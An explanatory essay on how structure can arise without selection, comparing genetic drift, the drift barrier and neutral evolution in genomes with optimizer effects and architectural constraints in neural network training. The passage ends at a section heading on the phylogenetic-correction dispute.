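# Structure That Selection Did Not Choose, in Genomes and in Neural Networks

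## What besides selection can fix structure in a genome or a network?

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes little by little. Evolution and training both produce intricate structure that no engineer designed. Biologists have argued for about half a century over whether every part of that structure is useful. More recently, people who study the insides of neural networks have had a similar argument over neurons that respond to unrelated things and single values that grow to thousands of times the usual size.

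Adaptive structure arose because it improved fitness (an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations) or lowered the loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce). Incidental structure arose for some other reason. In either system, selection pressure is the push toward a variant because it does better.

### Selection and drift

Natural selection requires only three conditions, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970): individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Mutation, the random alteration of DNA as it passes from parent to offspring, supplies the variation. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help.

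Populations also change through genetic drift, which is random change in how common gene variants (alleles) are. Drift happens because only a sample of the parents' gene copies reaches the next generation. In the standard model, which Charlesworth (2009) sets out, each of N parents carries two copies of a gene, and the next generation is 2N random draws from that pool. If two alleles are equally common at first, this is like tossing a fair coin 2N times. With 16 parents there are 32 tosses, and the share of heads typically differs from one half by about nine percentage points. With 10,000 parents, the typical difference is a third of a point. Each generation starts from the previous generation's frequencies, so the changes accumulate until one allele has replaced the other, and geneticists then call that allele fixed. Buri tested this in fruit flies, with eight males and eight females in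 each population and two eye-colour alleles at equal frequency. A Macmillan textbook figure of the results shows that the populations drifted apart and became fixed for one allele.

Real populations usually drift faster than their head count suggests, because some parents leave far more offspring than others. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as strongly as the real one. Mergeay (2024), in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, gives the example of 1,000 individuals that drift like an ideal population of 100, and cites an average ratio of effective size to head count of about 0.10. Lopsided breeding can push it lower. For N_m males and N_f females, Charlesworth's formula is

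$$\frac{1}{N_e} \approx \frac{1}{4N_m} + \frac{1}{4N_f}$$

so a herd of 10 bulls and 1,000 cows drifts like a population of about 40. Half the genes in every new generation have to come through those ten bulls.

How well selection works depends on the product of the effective population size, N_e, and the size of the advantage. An allele that raises fitness by 0.1 percent has a real advantage when N_e is a million, but when N_e is 100 it fares almost the same as an allele with no effect. The point at which selection becomes too weak to overcome drift is called the drift barrier. In *Evolution of Cellular Complexity* (2022), the evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch argues that much genomic complexity built up because selection in small populations was too weak to remove it.

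### Training by gradient descent

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss on one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Spreading probability evenly over 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, and assigning 90 percent to the right token gives a loss of about 0.1.

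The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. Computing it over all the data at every step would cost too much, so training uses a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. The result is a noisy estimate of the true slope, and this minibatch noise changes at every step. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, moves each weight w against its slope g, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the move:

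$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Adam, the more usual choice for language models, rescales the move for each weight separately:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far per step as a weight with large ones. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight fades toward zero unless its gradients counteract the decay.

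### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list that can be several thousand numbers long, and each position in the list is a coordinate. Every layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Some layers work on one token at a time, and their individual units are called neurons. Attention layers move information between tokens.

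Within an attention layer, each attention head gives every token it can draw on a score $s_i$, and a function with the name softmax converts the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For any finite scores, an attention head's weights are positive and sum to one. If a head can attend to four tokens and scores them equally, each gets a weight of 0.25, even when none of them is useful.

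Before each layer reads the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. A common version divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them, then applies a learned scale. Because all coordinates share one divisor, a single enormous coordinate makes the others small in the rescaled copy.

### Four sources of structure

Selection pressure is the familiar source of structure. Eyes improved as mutations spread because each gave slightly better vision. In a language model, the weights that put a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" have their values because training adjusted them in the direction that lowered the loss.

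Chance determined which eye-colour allele took over in each of Buri's fly populations. In a neural network, the random starting weights similarly determine which neuron takes on which role. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes, so there is no functional reason for neuron 17 to have a given role rather than neuron 402.

The mechanics of the search process can also fix structure. Chromosomes pass from parent to child in long stretches, so a useless variant can spread because it sits beside a beneficial one. Mergeay uses the term genetic draft for the loss of diversity this causes around a selected site. In a network, the choice of optimizer can have a similar effect. A network with two weights and one training example might have the loss $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$, which infinitely many pairs of weights bring to zero. If both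 weights start at zero, the slope for $w_2$ is always twice the slope for $w_1$, so SGD moves $w_2$ twice as far and ends at (1, 2). Adam divides each slope by its own typical size, which cancels the factor of two, so both weights end at 5/3. The two solutions fit the data equally well and differ only because of the optimizer.

A constraint is a limit on what forms are possible. For example, the softmax rule makes attention weights sum to one whatever the training data. In biology, "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" makes the best-known argument about constraints, starting with the architecture of a church in Venice.

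### Spandrels

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin, begins with the dome of St Mark's in Venice. The dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. The spandrels exist because of the arches, and mosaicists made use of them. They filled each of the four with an evangelist above and a man pouring water from a pitcher below, and the figures fit so well that a visitor might think the spandrels were made to hold them.

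Gould and Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of dividing an organism into traits, explaining each as a good design for some purpose, and looking for another explanation of the same kind when one fails. In one of their examples, David Barash had put a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive, toward both the dummy and their mates, on the first occasion. Barash took this as a defence against being cuckolded, which matters only before there are eggs. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds may have recognised the same dummy the second time, and that showing it for the first time after laying would test this. Morton and colleagues repeated the work on eastern bluebirds and found that no male attacked his mate at any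 stage, then proposed a new adaptive story that accommodated both results.

Drift is the first alternative on Gould and Lewontin's list. A new mutation with a fitness advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading, so drift eliminates about 98 out of 100 mutations that confer a 1 percent benefit. Their best biological case of constraint comes from the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, who studied a pattern of diverging lines that recurs across the molluscs in ribs, grooves and colour. In many clams the colours are hidden because the animal lives buried or under an opaque outer coat. In one species that lives on the branches of hydrozoans (relatives of jellyfish), the chevrons work as camouflage, and there the pattern varies much less between individuals. This suggests that selection has come to act on the pattern in that species but mostly not elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the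 pattern having arisen as camouflage.

The essay's style annoyed people. Queller (1995) parodied its title in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, which he subtitled a critique of a rhetorical programme. A handful of examples also cannot establish how common incidental structure is. But the logical point that a structure's usefulness is weak evidence about why it first appeared does not depend on knowing how common it is.

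### Origin and persistence

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, used the term exaptation for a feature that raises fitness now but that selection did not build for its present role. One of their examples, taken from Darwin, is the open seams between the skull bones of newborn mammals, which help the skull pass through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have the seams too, though they only have to get out of an egg, so the seams cannot have arisen for birth.

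An exaptation may have started as an adaptation for something else, as feathers perhaps did for warmth before any animal flew with them. Gould and Vrba wrote that a small feathered running dinosaur, ancestral to birds, would settle that case, and from the 1990s onward palaeontologists in China described feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. An exaptation may also have started with no use at all, a possibility Gould and Vrba thought biologists had badly neglected. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like the male's, and hyenas inspect one another's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading authority on the species, concluded that the female form evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that it was a by-product of high levels of male hormones, which selection had favoured for making females large and dominant. Racey and Skinner had found in 1979 that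 male and female spotted hyenas have similar levels of these hormones, while in the two related species they examined, females have much lower levels than males and lack the male-like genitals. The correlation fits the by-product account but doesn't prove it, and Gould and Vrba conceded that selection for the genitals could have raised the hormone levels instead.

Why a structure arose is a separate question from why it persists. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection*, tie the two questions to two kinds of selection. Positive selection spreads a new variant because it does better. Purifying selection removes variants that damage something already in place. A feature can spread by drift, come to matter later, and from then on persist under purifying selection, although positive selection never favoured it. They disagree with biologists who would count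 any DNA that contributes to fitness today as functional. They accept that history often doesn't matter for medical research, but it matters a great deal for explaining how a genome became complicated, because the same present-day evidence is compatible with quite different pasts.

The usual experiment on a network is to delete a component, or overwrite its output, and measure how much the loss rises. A large rise shows that the finished network depends on the component. The gradient would then tend to preserve it during further training, much as purifying selection does in a genome, but this would be true even if the component first arose by accident. Learning how it arose requires studying the training run itself, which is why the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra has urged people who interpret networks to think more like evolutionary biologists.

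### Required by what?

"The network needs this" can mean several things, and it pays to say which.

The task alone requires some structure. Any system that closes brackets correctly in computer code, whether a transformer or a person, must keep some record of which brackets are open.

Other structure is needed to do the task with a given architecture. Spandrels are an example. A dome on rounded arches must have them, but a dome on squinches, which are small arches set diagonally across the corners of a room, has none. Similarly, softmax forces an attention head to put its weight somewhere even when there is nothing useful to fetch, while a rule that allowed all the weights to be zero would not.

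Still other structure appears only under a particular training procedure, so it can hardly be called required. The pair of equal weights that Adam found is a small example, and Gould and Lewontin's land snails are a biological one. Populations of the West Indian snail *Cerion* on rocky, windy coasts almost always develop white, thick, squat shells, which looks like a response to the coast. But there are at least two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Which combination a given island has depends on history.

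Deletion experiments cannot show which of these levels a structure belongs to. In the two-weight network that Adam trained, setting $w_1$ to zero leaves a total of 10/3 instead of 5, so this network depends on $w_1$. Yet a network with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2.5$ solves the same problem perfectly.

### Where the analogy is weak

Selection and gradient descent have more in common mathematically than one might expect. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, starts from a standard result in population genetics: in one generation, a population's average genotype moves by its variance multiplied by the slope of fitness,

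$$\Delta\bar\phi = V f$$

This has the form of the SGD update, except that it moves uphill on fitness instead of downhill on loss, and the variance V acts as the learning rate. When the population is tightly clustered, f becomes an ordinary gradient. But Grimmer's equivalence holds for asexual populations, and to make SGD simulate evolution faithfully, he has to add random noise of a specific form to represent drift. Adam also needs a change to its running average of gradients.

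Ordinary training has no such noise term and no population. It keeps one copy of the network and computes the slope for every weight directly, whereas evolution arrives at a direction only because some blind variants leave more offspring than others. Arthur argues that adaptation can do without a population, using an example from Richard Dawkins. Guessing a 23-letter phrase at random, once a second, takes around 10^25 years, but a single combination lock that keeps each correct letter and spins only the rest finds the phrase in about ten minutes. So the lack of a population does not disqualify training as a kind of selection, but it does remove drift in the literal sense, since there are no parents to sample and hence no N_e. Minibatch noise is a poor substitute for drift because it is closer to an environment that changes with every generation, which Grimmer's model treats separately.

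## How can genomes grow complex without selection for complexity?

Michael Lynch's account of genome complexity depends on how much effective population size differs between species, a quantity that neural network training doesn't have. Lynch and Conery set out the argument in *The Origins of Genome Complexity* (2003) after comparing the complete genomes then available. Prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus) had between 350 and 6,000 genes in 0.6 to 7.6 million base pairs, or letters of DNA. Every well-studied animal and plant had more than 13,000 genes in at least 100 million base pairs. The DNA associated with just 30 human genes is as long as the entire genome of an average prokaryote.

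Genes alone don't account for the extra length. Animal and plant genes contain introns, stretches that the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out before it makes a protein. Mobile elements, sequences that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome, lie in and around the genes, and the human genome holds millions of them. Lynch and Conery doubted that complex bodies needed these additions, because cells have other ways to get several functions out of one gene, such as switching it on differently in different tissues, and because mobile elements have no obvious benefit. They proposed that populations shrank as organisms grew larger, which left selection too weak to remove slightly harmful additions.

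### The drift barrier

Chance largely determines whether a new mutation survives its first few generations, whether or not it is beneficial. In *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), a draft book chapter, Lynch considers a new mutation in one of N individuals, each carrying a single copy of the gene. Each of the N draws that form the next generation misses the mutation with probability 1 − 1/N, so the mutation is lost in one generation with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 0.37 for any sizeable N. A 10 percent fitness advantage, far larger than biologists usually see in nature, lowers that probability only to 0.33.

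To become fixed, the mutation has to survive this lottery generation after generation. Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura derived the probability in the 1950s. In a population with two copies of each gene, where each copy of the mutant changes fitness by s, a variant that starts at frequency p becomes fixed with probability

$$\phi(p) \approx \frac{1 - e^{-4N_e s p}}{1 - e^{-4N_e s}}$$

A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N, so its initial frequency p is 1/(2N). If it has no effect on fitness, its chance of fixation is also 1/(2N), since each of the 2N copies is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over.

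For a harmful mutation, s is −|s|. Writing S for 4N_e|s|, the denominator becomes 1 − e^S, and the numerator, whose exponent is tiny, becomes almost exactly −S/(2N). Dividing by the neutral probability gives the rate at which harmful mutations of this size become fixed, relative to neutral ones:

$$\frac{\phi_{\text{harmful}}}{\phi_{\text{neutral}}} \approx \frac{S}{e^{S} - 1}, \qquad S = 4N_e|s|$$

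The census population size N cancels, so the result depends only on N_e and the size of the harm, |s|. If an insertion of extra DNA reduces its carrier's expected number of offspring by three in every ten million, then |s| = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

| N_e | S | Fixation rate relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.012 | 0.99 |
| 10⁵ | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 10⁶ | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 10⁷ | 12 | 0.00007 |
| 10⁸ | 120 | about 10⁻⁵⁰ |

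The insertion is equally harmful in every row, but it spreads almost as freely as a harmless one would in the smallest population and never spreads in the largest. The drift barrier lies where S is about 1, or |s| about 1/(4N_e). The fixation rate falls steeply around this point but not all at once, so at S = 1 a harmful mutation still becomes fixed at 58 percent of the neutral rate.

The same limit applies to small advantages. Lynch puts the largest effective population sizes at about 10⁹, so no species can exploit an improvement that raises fitness by less than about one part in a billion. For an animal species with an effective population size of 10⁵, the limit is about one part in 100,000.

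Lynch accepts in *Evolutionary Population Genetics*, another draft chapter, that this explanation requires a substantial pool of mutations whose harm is mild enough for drift to fix them in small populations but not in large ones. If every mutation were either disastrous or exactly neutral, N_e would make no difference to its fate.

### How strongly real species drift

Nobody can count an effective population size directly, so geneticists infer it from silent sites, positions where a change of letter leaves the protein the same. Mutation makes two copies of a gene differ at a rate of 2u per site per generation, where u is the mutation rate. Drift removes differences at a rate of 1/(2N_e). When the two balance, the average difference per site is

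$$\theta = 4N_e u$$

and dividing by a separate estimate of u gives N_e. (In organisms with one copy of each gene, the 4 becomes a 2.) Lynch and Conery's estimates ran from 10⁴ to 10⁵ for vertebrates, through 10⁵ to 10⁶ for invertebrates and 10⁷ to 10⁸ for many single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), to more than 10⁸ for most prokaryotes.

These numbers are tiny compared with actual population sizes. Lynch estimates that an average bacterial species has around 10²¹ members. He attributes most of the gap to linkage on chromosomes, since a larger population also carries more mutations that can make neighbouring variants more or less common.

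### Extra DNA as a target for mutation

A new intron can harm the organism even if the cell cuts it out perfectly every time. The cell recognises where an intron begins and ends by particular letters, and Lynch and Conery estimate that between 10 and 30 positions must be right. A mutation at any of them can disable the gene. The intron therefore raises the gene's risk of breaking in each generation by roughly the number of sensitive positions n times the mutation rate u. With 30 positions and the mammalian rate of about 10⁻⁸ per site, the added risk is 3 × 10⁻⁷, the value in the table. The mutational-hazard hypothesis extends this to extra DNA in general. It proposes that extra DNA is slightly harmful because it gives mutation more ways to do damage, and that it accumulates where drift is too strong for selection to keep it out.

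However, the table shows a sharper contrast between species than the hazard alone can explain, because it holds the selective disadvantage of an insertion constant. Species with large populations also have lower mutation rates, which make each insertion less hazardous. Since |s| = nu, S equals n times θ. With 25 sensitive positions and the average θ of about 0.10 that Lynch gives for prokaryotes, S is 2.5, and the insertion becomes fixed at about 22 percent of the neutral rate. For a vertebrate with a θ of 0.01, it becomes fixed at 88 percent of the neutral rate. A fourfold reduction in the fixation rate can add up over hundreds of millions of years, but it is far smaller than the reduction implied by the 10⁻⁵⁰ in the last row.

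Lynch's *Evolution of Cellular Complexity* also accounts for the energy needed to build and maintain the extra parts. A given stretch of DNA takes a larger share of a small cell's energy budget than of a large cell's, which is another reason selection against it is stronger in bacteria.

Intron numbers roughly fit the pattern. Most multicellular species have four to seven introns per gene, and most single-celled eukaryotes have fewer than two. When Lynch and Conery wrote, researchers had found only two introns in the parasite *Trypanosoma* and one in *Giardia*. Introns were expected to spread only where N_e|s| was below about 1. In the data, they became common once genomes exceeded roughly 10 million base pairs, which corresponds to an N_eu of about 0.015. Multiplying that by 10 to 30 sensitive positions gives an N_e|s| of 0.15 to 0.45. Counting insertions and deletions as well as single-letter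 changes would raise this estimate somewhat. Lynch and Conery called the agreement reasonable, and with inputs this rough, a match within a factor of ten is about as close as one could expect.

Mobile elements complicate this further because they reproduce. Each element eventually picks up a mutation that disables it, so a family of elements survives only if an average working member leaves at least one successful new copy before that happens. Many insertions are harmful, and as N_e increases, a smaller fraction of insertions are mild enough to drift to fixation. Above some critical N_e, the family dies out. For single-celled eukaryotes, Lynch and Conery estimated this critical N_e at about 7 × 10⁷ for elements that copy themselves through RNA and 2 × 10⁷ for those that cut and paste their DNA. All the species they examined with genomes above about 100 million base pairs had all three major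 classes of element.

The hazard is the product of target size and mutation rate, so species with the same N_e but different mutation rates should also end up with different genomes. Lynch, Koskella and Schaack examined this in 2006 using mitochondria and chloroplasts, which have small genomes of their own. Animal mitochondrial genomes are compact, while those of land plants are large and full of non-coding DNA. Effective population sizes are similar in the two groups, so N_e cannot explain the difference. The mutation rate is much higher in animal mitochondria, which makes extra DNA more dangerous there.

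The 2003 comparison also showed that genome size falls as N_eu rises, though biologists have since disputed the statistics behind that correlation. Lynch and Conery made predictions that do not depend on the correlation. Carnivores are rarer than related herbivores, so their genomes should have more of the features associated with small populations. Free-living prokaryotes whose N_e has been small for a long time, if any are found, should have acquired many of the features of eukaryotic genomes.

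### Why mutation rates stop falling

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour copying DNA as accurately as possible. But no organism copies it perfectly, and mutation rates differ about a thousandfold between species, from around 10⁻¹¹ per site per generation in some single-celled eukaryotes to 10⁻⁸ in some mammals.

Lynch's explanation depends on how weakly selection favors accurate copying of DNA. A mutator is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate, for example by making the DNA-copying enzyme less accurate. It does its carrier little direct harm, so selection acts against it mainly through the harmful mutations it causes. In an asexual species, the mutator stays linked to all of these mutations, and its disadvantage equals the number of extra harmful mutations it produces per genome per generation. In a sexual species, reshuffling separates the mutator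 from a typical new mutation after about two generations. This multiplies the disadvantage by about 2s, where s is the fraction by which one mutation lowers fitness. If each mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent, selection against the mutator is about 50 times weaker than in an asexual species.

Each improvement in accuracy also brings a smaller benefit than the last, because preventing a tenth of the remaining errors helps less when fewer remain. Once the benefit drops below about 1/N_e, drift is stronger than selection and the mutation rate stops falling. As expected, species with larger populations have lower mutation rates.

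Researchers measure these rates by breeding lines from a single offspring, or a single pair of siblings, in every generation. That keeps N_e at 1 or 2, so selection removes few mutations, and sequencing the genomes at the end reveals nearly every mutation that arose. Single-celled eukaryotes have lower measured rates per site than bacteria with similar N_e. Their genomes contain many more genes, so there are more places where a mutation can do harm. When Lynch multiplies the rate per site by the amount of protein-coding DNA, the two groups fall on one line when plotted against N_e.

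A physical limit on copying accuracy doesn't explain these mutation rates, though it would be simpler. The human rate per cell division in the reproductive line is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, close to the best rates in single-celled species and 10 to 100 times lower than in various other human tissues. So human cells can copy DNA far more accurately than most of them do. Lynch also proposes that the specialised enzymes cells use to copy past damaged DNA make many errors because they copy so little DNA that selection on their accuracy is weak. Some biologists instead see these errors as an adaptation that generates useful variation in times of stress.

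The comparison is least convincing among close relatives. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?*, a review, accepts that the gap between single-celled eukaryotes and vertebrates fits the hypothesis, but doubts that it explains differences within vertebrates, or even mammals, whose effective population sizes vary much less. Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025), in *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, found that reproductive longevity also matters. Longer-lived species pass on more mutations, but fewer than they otherwise would, because selection has lowered the mutation rate in their reproductive cells.

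The same reasoning should apply to any piece of cellular machinery, and *GTDrift* (Bénitière, Duret and Necsulea, 2024) describes how to use it to test whether alternative splicing is useful. Cells often cut the introns out of one gene in several ways, producing several versions of its RNA, and biologists have commonly assumed that this is useful because it gets more products out of each gene. If alternative splicing is mostly useful, it should be more frequent in species with large N_e, where selection is better at promoting it, and if it is mostly error, it should be less frequent in those species. The same group had earlier concluded from this test that most alternative splicing is non-functional, although some versions are clearly beneficial.

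### Duplicate genes that divide one job

Cells sometimes copy a stretch of DNA twice by accident, and the next generation inherits two copies of a gene. A given gene is duplicated about as often as a given DNA letter mutates. Nearly all the duplicates disappear by drift, and when one does become fixed, a mutation typically silences it or the original within about a million generations.

Yet far more duplicates than this predicts survived whole-genome duplications, such as those in the ancestors of yeast and of the ray-finned fishes. The traditional explanation was neofunctionalization, in which one copy acquires a new and useful function while the other keeps the old one, but too many duplicates survived for this to explain most of them. Their value as backups doesn't explain it either. A backup is useful only when the original is broken, and the original breaks about as often as the backup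 does, so the advantage is normally too small to overcome drift.

Subfunctionalization needs no beneficial mutation. Suppose a gene is active in the liver and the brain, with a separate DNA switch for each. After duplication, a mutation destroys the liver switch of one copy, and the organism doesn't suffer because the other copy still works in the liver. Later, a mutation destroys the brain switch of the other copy. The organism now needs both genes to do what one did before, so purifying selection will preserve both. A similar result follows if mutations reduce each copy's output until neither produces enough alone.

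Two genes that split the functions of one are slightly worse than the original, because they have twice as many places where a mutation can do damage and use more energy. This disadvantage hardly matters in a small population, but in a large one selection opposes the split. A duplicate also takes longer to drift to fixation in a large population, which gives mutations more time to disable it completely. Neofunctionalization, by contrast, should be more likely in large populations, which produce more of the rare beneficial mutations it depends on.

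Lynch and Conery estimated the age of gene duplicates from the number of silent-site changes between the two copies. Genes duplicated at about the same rate in animals as in single-celled eukaryotes, but animals lost their duplicates more slowly. They estimated that half the duplicates are lost by the time silent sites have diverged by about 1.6 percent in single-celled species and 3.9 percent in animals. This fits subfunctionalization, which predicts longer survival in small populations, but the comparison uses averages and doesn't show which process preserved a given pair of genes.

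The best evidence for individual pairs comes from related species that never had the duplication. In baker's yeast, the gene Orc1 helps copy chromosomes, and the gene Sir3 helps keep parts of them switched off. *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a yeast that branched off before the genome doubled, does both jobs with one gene.

Another case is a pump in yeast cells with a ring of six protein units. Most eukaryotes build the ring from two kinds of protein, and fungi use three. The third kind arose by duplication, and Finnigan and colleagues showed in 2012 that each copy had since lost the ability to bind a neighbour on one side. The ring now closes only if both copies are present and in the right places. According to *Evolution of Cellular Complexity*, there is no evidence that the more complex ring has made yeast fitter.

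### Dependencies that are hard to undo

Arlin Stoltzfus proposed a related idea, constructive neutral evolution, in 1999. It does not require a duplicate gene. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains that it reverses the usual order of events.

Suppose protein A works on its own, and protein B happens to stick to it without affecting what either does. B now covers part of A's surface and holds it steady. Mutations that would once have made A fall apart are harmless as long as B is there, so purifying selection no longer removes them, and some become fixed by drift. After enough of them, A cannot function without B. A biologist who deletes B at this point will see A fail and may wrongly conclude that B evolved to stabilise A, which became unstable only after B began binding to it.

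A's dependence on B is much harder to lose than to gain. If A has picked up ten mutations that are harmful without B, losing B becomes safe only when all ten have reverted, and until then selection doesn't favor reverting any of them. More proteins can become attached in the same way, so the complex grows more easily than it shrinks.

Lynch regards this as plausible but incomplete. B has to be plentiful enough that the cell can spare some of it, which is odd because making surplus protein uses energy, although gene duplication would supply a temporary surplus. The chance attachment must also last long enough for A to become dependent, and A must then be unable to return to independence. Except in the case of gene duplication, nobody has worked out the population genetics that would satisfy all these conditions. Lynch guesses that the process works where the initial attachment is at most very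 slightly harmful and N_e is small enough for drift to outweigh selection against it.

The enzyme RNase P is probably his best example. It makes a single cut in the precursors of transfer RNA, the molecules that carry amino acids to the ribosome to be built into proteins. In bacteria it consists of an RNA molecule and one protein, while in archaea and eukaryotes the RNA comes with five to ten proteins. These additional proteins seem mainly to stabilise the complex, yet it isn't unusually stable. The RNA in archaea and eukaryotes has lost some of the internal contacts that hold the bacterial RNA together, as one would expect if the proteins had made them unnecessary.

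A few species do the job with a protein and no RNA. When researchers put this simpler enzyme into species that normally use the elaborate one, it worked without apparent harm, so the task itself does not require the elaborate version. Some biologists argue that the extra proteins brought additional functions, but Lynch replies that no one has shown that a simpler structure couldn't perform those as well.

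Ribosomes are a harder case to judge. A bacterial ribosome has about 54 proteins and a eukaryotic one about 79, and assembling the eukaryotic one takes around 200 further proteins, while bacteria need only a handful. The eukaryotic ribosome isn't generally faster. The bacterium *E. coli* adds about 20 amino acids a second, baker's yeast about 10 and mouse stem cells about 6, though the ranges overlap, since the fungus *Neurospora* reaches 17 and the bacterium *Streptomyces* only 3. The eukaryotic ribosome doesn't seem more accurate either. But these are the benefits biologists have thought to measure, and the extra proteins could have others.

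### What Lynch leaves to selection

Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, attacked recent papers by physicists, chemists and geologists who had proposed general laws of increasing complexity. He saw no evidence for their view of natural selection as a relentless pursuit of complexity. He concluded that expansions of genomic and molecular complexity occurred in a small number of lineages and were "unavoidable consequences of a reduction in the efficiency of selection". The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne quoted this passage approvingly in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), but disagreed that the number of lineages was small, arguing that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors. Others give selection a larger role, for instance through ecosystems that reward a division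 of labour. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* reports no consensus on why life's maximum complexity has risen.

Selection is still needed to explain the eye, because drift has no tendency to push a long series of changes toward better sight. The formula for how often harmful insertions drift to fixation in a small population also shows how strongly selection favors improvements. A beneficial mutation becomes fixed at S/(1 − e^(−S)) times the neutral rate, where S is now 4N_es. If a mutation improves vision enough to raise fitness by 0.1 percent, S is 40 even when N_e is only 10⁴, so the mutation becomes fixed at 40 times the neutral rate.

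Lynch considers it well established that selection can spread beneficial mutations, and he thinks it surely promoted the evolution of roots in plants and predation in animals. But he questions whether every genetic change that accompanied such transitions was necessary for them, or whether some were by-products of smaller populations.

He also expects selection to use structure that it did not build. Once introns had spread through most genes, they made alternative splicing possible, and in some lineages cells use them to detect faulty RNA. Gene duplication can also lead to improvements. Baker's yeast has one gene, Gal1, for an enzyme that processes the sugar galactose, and another, Gal3, that switches the pathway on. In *K. lactis* a single gene does both jobs, which limited the fine-tuning of its control sites. After duplication divided the jobs between two genes, baker's yeast evolved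 much tighter control over when it processes galactose.

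## Does the evidence show that drift made genomes complex?

The best-known evidence for Lynch's account is a correlation between genome size and N_eu, which is effective population size times mutation rate. In 2003, Lynch and Conery compared 30 species from bacteria to mammals and found that those with a higher N_eu tended to have smaller genomes. On logarithmic scales, N_eu accounted for 66 percent of the variation in genome size, which is very high for a single variable across such different species.

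### Why related species are not independent data

A regression treats each species as separate evidence. Suppose one ancient species happened to have a small population and a large genome, and 50 living species inherited both. A plot of those species would have 50 points in the same corner, although the combination arose only once.

Whitney and Garland (2010), in *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?*, illustrate the problem with eight imaginary species in two families of four. Within each family, species with a higher value of one trait tend to have a lower value of the other. But one family has higher values of both traits, so a line fitted to all eight species slopes upward. The line accounts for 62% of the variation (r² = 0.62), and the result looks statistically significant (P = 0.02). The usual remedy is to compare relatives with one another, taking the difference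 in each trait at every fork in the family tree. Eight species give seven differences in each trait, and the two traits clearly rise together only at the oldest fork, which separates the two families. With these differences as the data, r² drops to 0.01.

Whitney and Garland applied this correction to genome size in the 29 species for which Lynch and Conery published data, and to six other genomic features for which fewer species had data. The slopes below are on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1.17 means that a tenfold increase in N_eu goes with a genome about one-fifteenth the size, and a slope of −0.33 means that it goes with a genome about half the size.

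| Feature | Species | Slope, uncorrected | P | Slope, corrected | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome size | 29 | −1.17 | <0.001 | −0.33 | 0.137 |
| Gene number | 28 | −0.54 | <0.001 | −0.15 | 0.187 |
| Half-life of gene duplicates | 9 | −0.03 | 0.028 | −0.01 | 0.335 |
| Intron size | 15 | −0.68 | 0.011 | −0.36 | 0.187 |
| Intron number | 15 | −1.06 | 0.084 | −0.75 | 0.291 |
| Number of mobile elements | 18 | −2.27 | 0.010 | −0.29 | 0.707 |
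| Mobile elements as share of genome | 18 | −0.56 | 0.017 | −0.07 | 0.740 |

All seven corrected slopes are still negative, as Lynch's theory predicts, but none differs significantly from zero. Whitney and Garland acknowledge that they may have had too few species to detect a real effect. The correction also correctly counts an ancient change only once, but if drift enlarged genomes in just a few ancient lineages, as Lynch believes, then there are only a few data points, too few for any method to reveal much. So the reanalysis removes most of the support that the 66 percent figure gave the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

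### The dispute over the correction

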